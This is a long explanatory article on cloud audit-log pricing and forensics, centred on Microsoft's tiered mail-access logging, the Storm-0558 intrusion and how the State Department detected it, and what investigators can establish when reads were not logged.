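Microsoft's pricing became a political issue after the SolarWinds intrusions, which became public in December 2020. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Smith told a US House of Representatives hearing on 26 February 2021 that once the hackers were inside a victim's network, they looked for passwords and keys to its cloud services, including email. He said Microsoft had identified and notified 60 customers who were victims.

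Representative Val Demings asked whether customers could identify unauthorised access to their Office 365 accounts from their own logs. Smith said they could, alone or with outside help, and described Microsoft's own monitoring as an added service. Customers would have less need for detailed logs if that monitoring reliably caught intruders, but the State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did.

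Smith's "yes" left out a lot. In later written answers to Congress, Microsoft (2021) described what federal customers received under each plan. The two levels were then called Basic Audit and Advanced Audit, the predecessors of Purview Audit (Standard) and Purview Audit (Premium).

| | Basic Audit | Advanced Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Events | More than 400 | The same, plus two about users accessing and sending mail |
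| Retention | 90 days | One year for mail, document and sign-in records, and up to 10 years with an add-on |
| Government licences | Office 365 F3, G1 and G3, and Microsoft 365 G3 | Office 365 G5 and Microsoft 365 G5, or Microsoft 365 G3 with an add-on |

Advanced Audit added two events for customers in the government clouds and four for other customers. The additional two recorded searches that users ran in their mail and in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

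Advanced Audit added only a few events to Basic Audit, but they included the record of which mail someone had opened. A Basic Audit customer might find a suspicious sign-in and not be able to tell which messages the intruder had read. When Microsoft brought Advanced Audit to its government clouds, it promoted the product as a way to investigate events more than 90 days old, so a buyer could easily have thought it only kept logs for longer.

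The bundling made it difficult to buy only the missing record. The smallest add-on that extended an agency's retention from 90 days to a year was Microsoft 365 G5 eDiscovery and Audit, which also included features unrelated to Advanced Audit. When Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, asked Microsoft for the price difference between the licences, the company answered that pricing depended on many factors and gave no figure.

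#### A free year

Langevin told Nextgov (*Hearing on Hack Prompts Call for Review of Government's Cloud Procurement*, 2021) that the idea of security logging as a "profit center" worried him. He accepted that security costs money but thought something as basic as logging shouldn't carry an "upcharge". He hoped the government would use its bulk buying power to get better terms.

In April 2021, Microsoft offered all federal customers of its government cloud a one-year free trial of Advanced Audit. Langevin welcomed the offer but told reporters that "this buys us a year". A free trial is also a common sales technique. An agency that had built its security procedures around the extra log entries would have found it hard to give them up when the year ended.

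Later in 2021, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which told agencies to collect more logs and keep them longer. Microsoft responded with discounts to reduce the cost of the extra storage. The discounts presumably helped agencies, but the memorandum also gave them a reason to buy more from Microsoft, because it required agencies to keep logs without requiring suppliers to include them at no extra charge.

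Microsoft kept mail-access logs in its more expensive plan until after the Storm-0558 intrusion, when it agreed to include them in the standard plan. By 2023, CISA had spent several years identifying logs that were critical for detecting intruders but cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. Some members of Congress had been calling for free logs since the SolarWinds incident, according to Federal News Network.

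#### Was it about storage?

Microsoft has not published what the mail-access entries cost it, so the cost can only be estimated roughly. If an organisation has 10,000 employees and each mailbox produces 200 entries a day of 1,500 bytes each, the entries take up 3 GB a day, or 540 GB over 180 days. At the AWS rates used earlier, storing that would cost about $12 a month, even without compression. Loading each month's entries into a searchable store would add about $70. The total is less than one cent per employee per month.

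Microsoft's costs are surely different, and the estimate leaves out the engineers who built the feature. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be less than 10 cents per employee. Microsoft's top licences cost tens of dollars per user per month. Most of that price is for features other than the audit log, but storage costs alone can't explain why an organisation needed such a licence or an add-on to see who had read its mail.

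A more ordinary explanation is that software companies sell several versions of a product and put the features that large, cautious customers want in the most expensive one. They do this with all sorts of features, and it lets them charge small customers less. But a small customer's data can be stolen just as easily as a large one's, and the small customer will discover that its plan didn't include the audit log when it needs the log to investigate the theft.

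Smith's explanation looks incomplete, because Microsoft was able to include the entries for standard customers once the pressure was great enough. This doesn't prove Langevin's suspicion. Microsoft sold the log in a bundle, so outsiders can't tell how much money it made from the log or whether anyone at the company saw logging as a source of profit.

Microsoft's terms, quoted in a blog post by kurtsh (2026), still require an E5 licence or an equivalent add-on to keep an entry for more than 180 days and up to a year. The licence must belong to the user whose activity produced the entry, so a company that buys E5 only for its executives will lose everyone else's older records. Charging for longer retention is easier to defend, because customers can export their entries before the 180 days run out.

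### Other services that tie access records to the plan

Other cloud providers besides Microsoft have sold detailed logs this way. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted in 2024 that some still offered them only in a paid package, and that records like Microsoft's mail-access entries did not exist for every kind of critical business data.

Snowflake, a data warehouse company, has restricted its Access History feature, which lists the tables and columns each query read, to the Enterprise edition and above. Customers on the cheaper Standard edition still get the text of past queries, which is often enough for an investigator to work out what someone took. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to copy data from many Snowflake customers. Those without Access History had a harder time working out what was taken, but unlike Microsoft customers without mail-access entries, they still had some record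 of it.

The gap was wider at Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records. In 2025, its detailed activity log, Event Monitoring, was a paid extra. Customers who didn't buy it received only a handful of event types, such as logins, and could look back just one day. That year, several groups of thieves exported records from Salesforce customers' accounts, some by tricking employees over the phone and others with credentials stolen from a connected application. A victim without Event Monitoring would have struggled to work out which records were stolen, particularly if it learned of the theft weeks later.

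### What customers and providers should do, according to CIS and the Board

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a non-profit organisation that publishes checklists of secure settings, called benchmarks. In its AWS benchmark, CIS advises customers to record reads as well as writes, and warns that this may significantly increase the number of events and the bill. Tenable, which makes security scanners, reproduces this advice in *Ensure that object-level logging for read events is enabled for S3 buckets*, a version of the check that it has since replaced.

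CIS puts read logging in Level 2, the stricter part of its benchmark, which is intended for organisations willing to accept some cost or inconvenience for better security. A company can therefore meet every Level 1 recommendation and have no record of who downloads its files. Tenable notes that its scanner doesn't perform this check, so a clean scan doesn't show that read logging is on, and somebody has to look at the settings.

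The item applies equally to a bucket of backups and a bucket of website pictures, which makes it simple to audit but may defeat its purpose. A company that sees the projected bill for its busiest bucket could reject the whole recommendation, even though covering only its backups would have cost a dollar or two.

The sample command in the instructions selects only read events, and does so for management events too. An administrator who ran it as printed, without adding a second selector, could set up a trail that records downloads but misses configuration changes.

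CIS addresses the customer, whereas the Board put most of the responsibility on providers. The Board's Recommendation 4 describes the practice of selling detailed logs in a paid package and concludes, "This course of business should stop." In the Board's view, the core service should include the information that customers need to detect an intrusion or measure its extent, though providers could still charge for tools that analyse it. This distinction seems sensible, because a customer can still buy better analysis after a break-in.

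The Board goes further in Recommendation 10, calling on providers to agree on a minimum standard for default logging through a task force led by CISA. Providers would log every access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, give customers these logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. In Recommendation 24, the Board asks for similar terms in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The Board could only advise, so its recommendations did not bind the providers.

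CISA's guidance to technology companies similarly asks for good audit logs at "no extra charge or additional configuration", as Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reported. Read logging for ordinary files is off by default on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure, so all three fall short of the second condition, whatever they charge.

Taken literally, Recommendation 10 would cover the busiest buckets as well as the quietest, and someone would have to pay for the logging. If AWS added its present logging charge to the price of a read, 100,000 GET requests would cost 14 cents instead of 4. A company with a million reads a month would pay an extra dollar, and one with 10 billion would pay an extra $10,000. Quite possibly, that $10,000 would pay for logging strangers' views of public files, so any such standard would need an exemption for files that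 the owner has deliberately made public.

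## How did the State Department notice the Storm-0558 intrusion?

On 16 June 2023, an analyst at the US State Department saw several alerts from a rule the department's security team had written to detect unusual access to email. The rule relied on a Microsoft 365 audit event called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to items in a mailbox. The department could use that event because it had bought G5, Microsoft's top licence for governments, which included Purview Audit (Premium).

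The department very probably couldn't have noticed the intrusion without that licence, but the licence provided only the raw log entries. The security team had about three years' experience of odd mailbox access, wrote its own rule to detect it, and followed up an alert that could easily have been another false alarm.

### Logins that Microsoft never issued

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the Cyber Safety Review Board linked to the Chinese government. The group has been active since about 2000. Microsoft has mostly seen it spy on American and European government bodies, media companies, think tanks, telecommunications firms, and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs.

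When someone signs in to their email, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a piece of data that proves they have signed in, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Storm-0558 had stolen one of these keys, though Microsoft could not establish how, and used it to sign its own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to get into company and government mailboxes too.

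The mail service therefore treated the intruders as the mailboxes' owners. They didn't need to guess a password or get past a second sign-in check, so they left no run of failed attempts to notice. Microsoft's identity service hadn't issued the tokens, so it presumably recorded no sign-in either.

The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Board. Some early reports gave a slightly higher figure for organisations. *Microsoft mitigated an attack by Chinese threat actor Storm-0558* (Paganini, 2023), for example, put it at about 25. The organisations included four foreign government bodies and three think tanks, and at least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. Among the victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, then US ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon.

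The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to Fortune (2023), US officials said none of the breached systems or stolen data were classified. Unclassified mail can still be useful to a foreign government, particularly when it belongs to people preparing for talks with that government.

The key could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, so 22 organisations is a small number. Microsoft told the Board that the group seemed to have chosen its targets by weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of discovery. If so, the small scale also helped to hide the intrusion, because a few extra readers in a few mailboxes barely change a large organisation's total email traffic.

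Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023. The Board heard that the access may have begun earlier, because logs normally covered only the previous 30 days. Neither Microsoft nor any of the victims noticed the intrusion for at least a month.

### What triggers a MailItemsAccessed entry

Exchange Online logs a MailItemsAccessed event when a person or program accesses mail in a mailbox, even if there is no sign that anyone read it. Microsoft designed the event partly so that an organisation could show that an intruder had not accessed a particular message. A hospital, for example, may have to report a breach of patients' records unless it can prove that those records stayed private.

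The event covers every protocol that mail programs use to connect to the server, from the older POP and IMAP to the web requests that modern applications send, so an intruder can't avoid being logged by switching mail programs.

Microsoft records two kinds of access differently:

| | Synchronised mail | Individually opened mail |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Outlook's desktop program copies mail to a computer | A person or program fetches one message |
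| What the entry identifies | The folder | Each message, by its ID |
| How Microsoft limits the volume | One event for the folder, not one per message | One entry for all the messages opened within two minutes |
| What an investigator should assume | The reader has everything in the folder | The reader has the listed messages |

Microsoft calls access to an individual message "bind" access. The log records synchronisation by folder, because an entry for every copied message would make the log enormous, so it doesn't show which messages the program copied. Someone who has synchronised a mailbox can then disconnect from the internet and read the mail without creating any more entries. Microsoft therefore advises investigators who find synchronisation that used the same address and mail protocol as an intruder to treat the whole mailbox as stolen.

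Storm-0558 used Outlook's web version and requests to its API, not the desktop program, so its log entries presumably listed individual messages, which would have shown the State Department what was taken. There would also have been few entries, so an alarm that counted them might not have gone off. A program that fetched one message a second would put 120 messages in each two-minute entry, so 60,000 messages would produce only about 500 entries.

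Microsoft also removes duplicate log entries. If the same reader opens a message twice within an hour, the second access normally leaves no new entry unless certain details differ, including the network address, the mail program and the session. An intruder who opens a message just after its owner has read it will therefore normally leave a separate entry.

The entries that revealed Storm-0558 had an unusual value in two other fields, ClientAppID and AppID, which identify the application that opened the mailbox. This detail comes from *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory from CISA and the FBI. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled and patient intruders, who often work for a government.) The advisory does not name the federal agency involved, but the Board's account makes clear that it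 was the State Department.

### How Big Yellow Taxi worked

The State Department called its rule "Big Yellow Taxi". The security team had used MailItemsAccessed to list all the applications that opened mailboxes in the department. The rule compared new activity with that baseline and raised an alert when something didn't match. Each alert included the application's identifier and other details, along with information about the mailboxes involved, so an analyst could begin investigating.

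Suppose three applications normally open an official's mailbox: Outlook on her office computer, a mail program on her phone, and a service that archives the department's email. Those three might produce 200 log entries on a busy day without triggering the rule. If a fourth application opens a single message, the rule raises an alert. This works even if nobody knows in advance that a Microsoft key is missing or what the intruder's network address is.

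A list of familiar applications would miss an intruder who used one of them. The Board also describes a check on how applications normally interact with Exchange Online, which could catch a familiar application that starts to behave differently. For instance, if the archive service usually copied new messages overnight, the check could flag it for reading one ambassador's old correspondence at midday. The Board doesn't publish the rule's thresholds or say which of these comparisons set off the alerts in June, but the advisory mentions an unexpected application identifier, which suggests it was the comparison against the list.

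Both comparisons depend on what is normal for a particular organisation. CISA and the FBI wrote that the application did not normally open mail in the department's systems. It may still have been common elsewhere, so a rule that looked for applications rare among all Microsoft customers might have missed it. The department had an advantage over Microsoft because its analysts could find out which programs the department used and ask about any they didn't recognise.

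The same method produces false alarms. If an embassy starts using a new calendar tool that reads invitations from staff mailboxes, the tool triggers alerts until somebody adds it to the list. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before June 2023, and the Board accepted that the activity that triggered the June alerts could have been normal.

Other organisations can now start from a ready-made rule built on a similar idea. Detection.FYI's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* reproduces one from Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs. Elastic cites the CISA and FBI advisory and rates the rule medium for both severity and tendency to raise false alarms. Those ratings seem about right given the State Department's experience, because new software will probably cause most alerts of this kind and a foreign intelligence service will cause one very occasionally.

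### From a moderate alert to a confirmed intrusion

On Thursday 15 June, the State Department's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems for intruders, detected anomalies in access to the mail systems. The Big Yellow Taxi alerts followed on Friday. The team classed them as a moderate-level event and contacted Microsoft the same day. According to Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, the company began investigating on 16 June, based on information from a customer.

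A moderate rating was reasonable, because the rule had been wrong before and the logins looked valid to the mail service. It was Friday, and Monday was a federal holiday. The State Department's team worked through the long weekend with help from Microsoft, although many security teams would have left a moderate alert until Tuesday.

By Monday 19 June, the department had confirmed that intruders had accessed six of its email accounts. The Board doesn't set out the analysts' reasoning step by step, but the identity of the mailbox owners clearly helped. The analysts quickly saw that these people were supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's coming visit to Beijing. Chinese intelligence had an obvious reason to target that group, while misconfigured office software would be unlikely to single it out.

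The department was also lucky that CISA staff were already there, looking for signs of intruders as part of a routine service it had requested. They began collecting data for the investigation, and the National Security Agency joined later. Few organisations have that kind of help available when an alert comes in.

On 21 June, the US government used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk from a server that the intruders had rented from an American company. The department found six more affected accounts between 21 and 24 June, and later found a thirteenth by analysing the server. The Board doesn't explain why the thirteenth account hadn't turned up earlier. Its log entries may have looked ordinary, or the analysts may not yet have known what to search for. Even with the premium log and a skilled team, the department couldn't immediately get a complete list of affected accounts from the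 log.

#### How quickly did the department notice?

The State Department told the FBI on 21 June that intruders had been in its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If those dates are right, the department noticed the intrusion two or three days after the first access. Capital One, by comparison, took nearly four months to learn that its data had been stolen.

The department was still finding affected accounts when it gave the FBI those dates, so the first access may have been earlier. But its premium plan should have kept mail records for a year, long enough for analysts to look back well before 13 June. The department's start date is therefore less likely than Microsoft's to have been determined by how far back the records went.

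Intruders were still reading the State Department's mail on 20 June, four days after it had called Microsoft. According to Microsoft's initial reports, they also took data from the Commerce Department on 21 June. The State Department had noticed the intrusion but couldn't stop it, because the key the intruders were using belonged to Microsoft and the department couldn't cancel it.

Elastic's instructions for its rule include the usual responses to a stolen password, such as changing the affected user's credentials and requiring a second sign-in check. These wouldn't have worked either, because an intruder who can sign new tokens doesn't need the password. CISA and the FBI told customers that stopping this activity was entirely Microsoft's responsibility. The State Department's alert was useful because it got Microsoft to investigate.

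#### What the log did not explain

The log entries showed that something unusual was opening mailboxes, but not how it had gained access. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected somebody's device. Only on 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, did it realise that they were using tokens its identity service had not issued.

According to the Board, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from those devices, particularly iPhones and other Apple mobile devices. That theory was wrong, and the search found nothing useful.

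Better customer logs might have shortened this stage. The Board noted that customers' logs didn't show how the tokens in this intrusion were related. It recommended linking every token to the login that produced it and showing customers that link. A customer could then have looked for tokens that didn't trace back to a real sign-in, which would have been much more direct evidence of the cause than an unfamiliar application.

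### Would the department have noticed without the paid log?

The State Department probably would not have noticed the intrusion without the premium plan, because Big Yellow Taxi would have had no log entries to examine. CISA and the FBI wrote that they were "not aware of other audit logs or events that would have detected this activity."

This is strong evidence, since CISA had people at the State Department when the alerts came in and worked from the department's logs. It doesn't prove that no other log would have worked, because the two agencies only didn't know of one when they published the advisory on 12 July 2023, less than four weeks after the discovery. But the Board reported about eight months later and didn't name another log that a customer could have used.

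The Board doesn't say where the department saw the anomalies of 15 June. They may well have come from MailItemsAccessed too, because the security team had built several checks on it. If they didn't, the department's first hint came from something other than the premium log, although the Board still credits the log with the discovery.

A simpler alarm, such as one triggered by access from China, might well have failed, because Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with normal traffic.

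#### CISA's attempt to repeat the theft

CISA tested whether the intruders could have taken the mail without creating MailItemsAccessed entries. It couldn't reproduce the whole intrusion, because forging the tokens required the stolen key, so it generated similar tokens through Outlook's web version, then made the same kind of API requests to extract email.

CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating the event. Later analysis of the intruders' software confirmed that CISA's test matched what they had done, except for the initial forgery. Microsoft was already watching for this kind of activity when CISA ran the test, and noticed it in an ordinary commercial account.

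The result makes the case for the log much stronger, because if the intruders could have switched to a way of reading mail that was harder to detect, the State Department might have caught them only because they were careless. The method they used should have left a record for every victim with the right licence, and a similar theft in future should leave one too. CISA therefore told other agencies to search for mail access by unexpected applications, though only those with a G5 licence could do so.

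However, a log entry would not necessarily have triggered an alert. CISA's test showed that the intruders had to leave entries, but the Board doesn't report whether those entries had to contain an unfamiliar application identifier. If the intruders could have used the identifier of a program that the department ran every day, the simplest version of the rule would not have flagged them. The check on applications' normal behaviour might still have caught them, but that check is harder to do well, especially if the intruders read mail slowly. The department may therefore have benefited from a mistake by Storm-0558, but the published accounts don't settle this.

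#### What Microsoft could have seen

The claim that only the paid log could have exposed the intruders applies only to customers. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion by looking for tokens that didn't match the way its own systems generated them. Google, for example, gives many of its tokens a unique number and records it in a database, so a forged token has no matching record.

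Such a check would have protected customers on every plan. It would also have tested for the forgery directly, so nobody would have needed to know which programs the State Department used for email. A customer's log was decisive in June 2023 partly because Microsoft was doing so little to detect forged tokens.

#### What the licence didn't buy

An organisation with G5 could still have missed the intrusion. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and it thought smaller ones would struggle to do so. If each mailbox produced 200 entries a day, as assumed earlier, a company with 10,000 employees would have to search two million entries a day for suspicious ones. Without a rule like Big Yellow Taxi, probably nobody would read them until an investigator needed them.

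CISA and the FBI advised organisations to turn on Purview Audit (Premium), put the logs where security staff could search them, check that Microsoft 365's main audit log was on, and learn what normal activity looked like. Only the first required the more expensive licence. Learning what is normal is probably the most work, because the list of normal applications changes whenever the organisation adopts new software.

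The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought G5, so most didn't have the log entries and couldn't go back afterwards to see what the intruders had read. Their failure to notice is therefore weak evidence of how much the State Department's own work added. There is almost no victim with the same log but no custom rule to compare the department with.

It also means the discovery may have depended on a single customer. If the State Department had bought a cheaper licence, there might have been no victim with the log, and the intruders could have continued until Microsoft noticed them or another organisation happened to. MailItemsAccessed was useful in June 2023, and the Board says it has also helped to expose other government-backed intrusions into Exchange Online.

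Customers no longer need G5 to get the event. But an organisation that wants an alert like the State Department's still has to find out which applications normally open its mailboxes and have somebody available to investigate when a new one appears.

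## What can be established after a theft if reads were not logged?

Without read logging, an owner can often establish that an intruder had access, and sometimes roughly how much data left, but rarely which files or messages the intruder took. Turning logging on afterwards doesn't recover the missing records. In June 2023, Microsoft turned on the premium log for some victims of Storm-0558, but the intruders had already been in their mail.

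### The Commerce Department's log started too late

Microsoft told the US Commerce Department on 23 June 2023 that intruders had got into the department's email. The department had no G5 licences, so Microsoft activated G5 logging for it. The new log showed mail access only from that point on. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had not collected the earlier entries, because the department didn't have the licences at the time.

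The Board's account suggests that, at least for Commerce, Microsoft had no hidden log entries that it could have released. CISA's playbook doesn't rule out that Microsoft held such entries.

The timing made the new log even less useful. Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June, one day after it contacted Commerce, so the log covered at most the very end of the intrusion. It could still help the department watch for the intruders' return. Microsoft saw them try to get back into mailboxes by phishing almost as soon as the key stopped working.

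Commerce also had trouble finding out when the intrusion began. Microsoft first gave 21 June as the date the intruders had accessed and taken data, but audit logs it supplied later recorded the first access on 6 June. A search of records starting from 21 June would have missed the first 15 days.

The earlier date was useful, but it doesn't show what the intruders read. A mailbox can hold years of messages, and someone with an hour of access can open any of them.

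### British investigators had to rely on Microsoft

Microsoft notified the first British organisation on 19 June. It initially told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about three affected accounts, then found more victims as it kept looking. None of the British victims had the enhanced log, and the Board says this made it harder for the NCSC to verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity.

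By the second week, the NCSC had turned from stopping the intruders to working out what they had taken. It briefed the most sensitive victims individually and asked them what the intruders might have copied from their email. A victim's description of a mailbox sets an upper limit on the loss but doesn't show which messages an intruder opened. The number of emails taken from British organisations remains unknown, whereas the State Department could report that about 60,000 of its emails were taken.

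The NCSC also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised systems or leave them running to study the intrusion. An investigator with no record of past activity may learn most from watching what the intruder does next, but that requires leaving the intruder some access.

Microsoft's first figure for British accounts was too low and its first date for Commerce was too late, probably because the investigation was still under way. But Microsoft's own mistakes had let the intruders in, and a victim without its own log had little means of checking what the company said.

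### No record of the key theft

Microsoft had a similar problem with the signing key that Storm-0558 used to forge login tokens. Microsoft knew the group had the key because it could find tokens signed with it, but it had no record of anyone copying the key.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to investigate them. Each team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. One hypothesis was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it, and another was that the group had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. The investigation was still going on nine months after the discovery. With a complete record of access to the key, Microsoft would probably have eliminated most of the hypotheses quickly.

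In September 2023, Microsoft appeared to have an answer. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described a chain of accidents:

1. In April 2021, a system that signed consumer logins crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program.
2. Crash dumps should leave out signing keys, but a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of operations) let the key into this one.
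3. The dump moved from an isolated network to a debugging environment on Microsoft's corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Microsoft believed at the time that it contained no key.
4. Microsoft's scans for stray credentials missed the key.
5. Storm-0558 broke into the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no evidence of the final step, the copying of the key. It wrote that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs showing the group taking the key this way, which it called the "most probable mechanism". But it presented the earlier steps as findings, so a customer could reasonably have concluded that the case was nearly resolved.

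Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft also corrected its account of the race condition, which could have let a dump leave the secure environment but had no effect on whether the key was in the dump.

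In the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. But the Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more probable than other explanations. These positions are consistent only if the key could have reached the debugging environment some other way.

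Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Storm-0558 got the signing key through an engineer's account. The group compromised an engineer's account between April and August 2021. The engineer had joined through Microsoft's purchase of Affirmed Networks, and Microsoft believes the group had infected the engineer's device before the purchase. The group also opened documents in SharePoint that year, apparently looking for information about identity systems. This shows that it had an interest in such keys and a way into the network, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the one in 2023.

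The Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the group stole the key. If the theft happened in 2021, about two years passed before anyone had a reason to look for it. Microsoft may have logged the theft and then deleted the entries on schedule, which would have left investigators with no more evidence of it than if Microsoft had logged nothing.

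Traffic records would hardly have helped, because a signing key is usually no more than a few kilobytes. Copying one adds less traffic than loading a picture on a web page.

The group's use of the key exposed the theft. After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems stopped signing with it, so any new signature had to come from the intruders, and Microsoft used this to trace their activity. The method works for signing keys because a thief gains nothing from forged signatures without presenting them to the owner's systems, but someone who copies a customer list can use it without contacting the owner again.

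Not knowing the route of a theft also makes it hard to prevent the next one. The Board noted that customers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had closed the weakness, and that the group might have taken other keys. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack*, the company says it responded by moving every token-signing key for Microsoft accounts and Entra ID into hardware security modules, which are designed to use a key without releasing it, or into specially protected virtual machines. It also replaces the keys automatically. These changes should block many possible routes, including ones Microsoft never identified. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* still describes the route as unknown in the public record.

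### Which records can stand in for a read log?

An investigator without read logs has to use records kept for other purposes. Some show how much data was transferred out, some show who was in the account, and a few identify a particular file.

| Record | How much left? | Who took it? | Which file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request counts | A rough indication | No | No |
| Transfer figures behind the bill | Yes, per bucket on AWS | No | Only if its size gives it away |
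| Network flow records | Yes, for traffic the owner's network carried | An address | No |
| Management events | No | A credential and an address | Occasionally, through decryption entries |
| Provider's internal logs | Depends on the provider | Often | Depends on the provider |
| Thief's server | At least what is still there | Possibly | Yes, if the files are still there |

#### Request counts and transfer figures

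Azure counts requests automatically. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage metrics* shows how a customer can get hourly totals of GetBlob requests, which are downloads, for a storage account. AWS offers request counts at one-minute intervals, but *Monitoring metrics with Amazon CloudWatch* says customers must opt in and pay for them. AWS's free daily metrics cover only what a bucket stores, so they don't change when someone copies the data.

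AWS customers can fall back on the usage report behind their bill. According to AWS, the report includes the bucket name, the number of requests and the amount of data transferred. It has separate hourly categories for data sent to the internet and data sent to EC2 (Amazon's rented machines) in the same region.

Free transfers within a region barely show on the bill, but AWS says the usage report gives the amount and cost of each type of transfer. The owner should therefore check the report too, although their own machines may produce the same kind of traffic.

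Request counts are a poor guide to how many files someone took. A single 2 TB file fetched in 64 MB pieces produces as many requests as 31,250 contracts opened once each. The number of bytes downloaded is more informative. Suppose a bucket holds one 5 GiB backup and some documents that add up to 300 MB. If 5 GiB left the bucket on a quiet Sunday, somebody very probably took the backup, because without it the thief would have had to download all the documents about 18 times to reach that total.

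Transfer figures are often better at ruling out a theft than at confirming one. If only 40 MB left a bucket all month, nobody took a full copy of a larger backup stored there during that time. The figures can't rule out the theft of a small file, or a theft from a bucket that sends out a terabyte a day.

A thief who copies data slowly can also go unnoticed in daily totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* describes a criminal called Azazel who spent weeks inside a medical-imaging company's systems and compromised 6 TB of data. Spread evenly over three weeks, that is about 290 GB a day, well below the 500 GiB at which Microsoft suggests an egress alert.

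#### Network flow records

Flow records list connections between machines, with the addresses, times and number of bytes but not the contents. They are useful if the thief works from a machine inside the owner's network, because the stolen data then crosses equipment the owner controls. If the thief downloads files directly from the storage service to a server elsewhere, the traffic bypasses that equipment and doesn't appear in the owner's flow records.

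Microsoft gave Commerce a set of IP addresses to search for across its network. A match would have shown contact between a Commerce machine and a server the intruders used. But Storm-0558 read the mail on Microsoft's servers, so finding no match would have been very weak evidence that a mailbox was safe.

Even when flow records capture a download from cloud storage, the connection is normally encrypted and the address belongs to a service that many customers share. The investigator can tell how much data came from the service, but not which bucket it came from.

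#### Management events

Management events are the best evidence of identity that AWS records by default, and they are more useful when combined with transfer figures. If a stolen key listed the buckets at 02:10 and one bucket sent out an unusual 5 GiB between 02:00 and 03:00, the owner has a good circumstantial case that the thief took a large amount of data. The case is weaker if a backup program also read the bucket in that hour, because hourly totals don't separate the backup's reads from the thief's.

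If the files were encrypted with AWS's key management service, the service's logs can provide more detail. By default, a log entry for the use of a key can include the file's name, which makes it nearly as good as a read log. With an option that reduces the number of calls to the key service, and so their cost, the entry includes only the bucket's name.

A lack of suspicious management events is weak evidence that no data was taken. An intruder who finds an access key in published code may also find the bucket and file names there, and can then download the file without listing anything first.

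#### The provider's internal logs

Microsoft could identify victims that had no premium log of their own. It told Commerce that some of its information came from additional logs available to its internal teams. It also obtained the software that Storm-0558 used to sign tokens, which helped it search its logs for more activity.

These logs were good evidence of whose mail the intruders had accessed and when. Commerce wanted them so it could make its own assessment, including of any effect on its bureaus. Microsoft shared only parts of the department's main audit log, and the Board found that the incomplete data prevented a full assessment. Victims in general had the same problem, because Microsoft could not provide some records and did not provide others.

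Providers also keep logs for a limited time, usually 30 days, which is why Microsoft's start date of 15 May 2023 is in doubt. The date has some separate support, because Microsoft found that the malicious activity began only days after the group set up its servers for the operation. But that finding covers only the servers Microsoft knows about, so an earlier start remains possible.

#### The thief's own server

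Of these sources, only a server that the thief used is likely to contain the stolen files. The disk image of 21 June 2023 came from such a server and led the State Department to its thirteenth affected account. The FBI and CISA each analysed the disk. The Board says the disk held valuable information about the intruders' attempts and later activity, but does not say whether it held any stolen mail.

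Investigators were fortunate that a US legal order could reach the hosting company. Microsoft also believes an earlier disruption had forced Storm-0558 to use simpler servers than usual, which were easier to identify once the investigation began.

Criminals sometimes expose their own servers by mistake. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes one that held data grouped by victim and logs indicating more than 900 successful break-ins. The security company CloudSEK found two of Azazel's servers, which held several terabytes of data from victims in six countries, including AI companies.

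According to Infosecurity Magazine, Azazel was unusual in keeping a dedicated 29 TB server for stolen data, connected to a 22 TB long-term store. Most of the gang's other affiliates used temporary cloud storage or rented servers, which presumably leave less for investigators to find. Finding a stolen file on such a server proves that the thief had it, but a file's absence proves very little, because the thief could have moved or deleted it.

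### The open container at 302.ai

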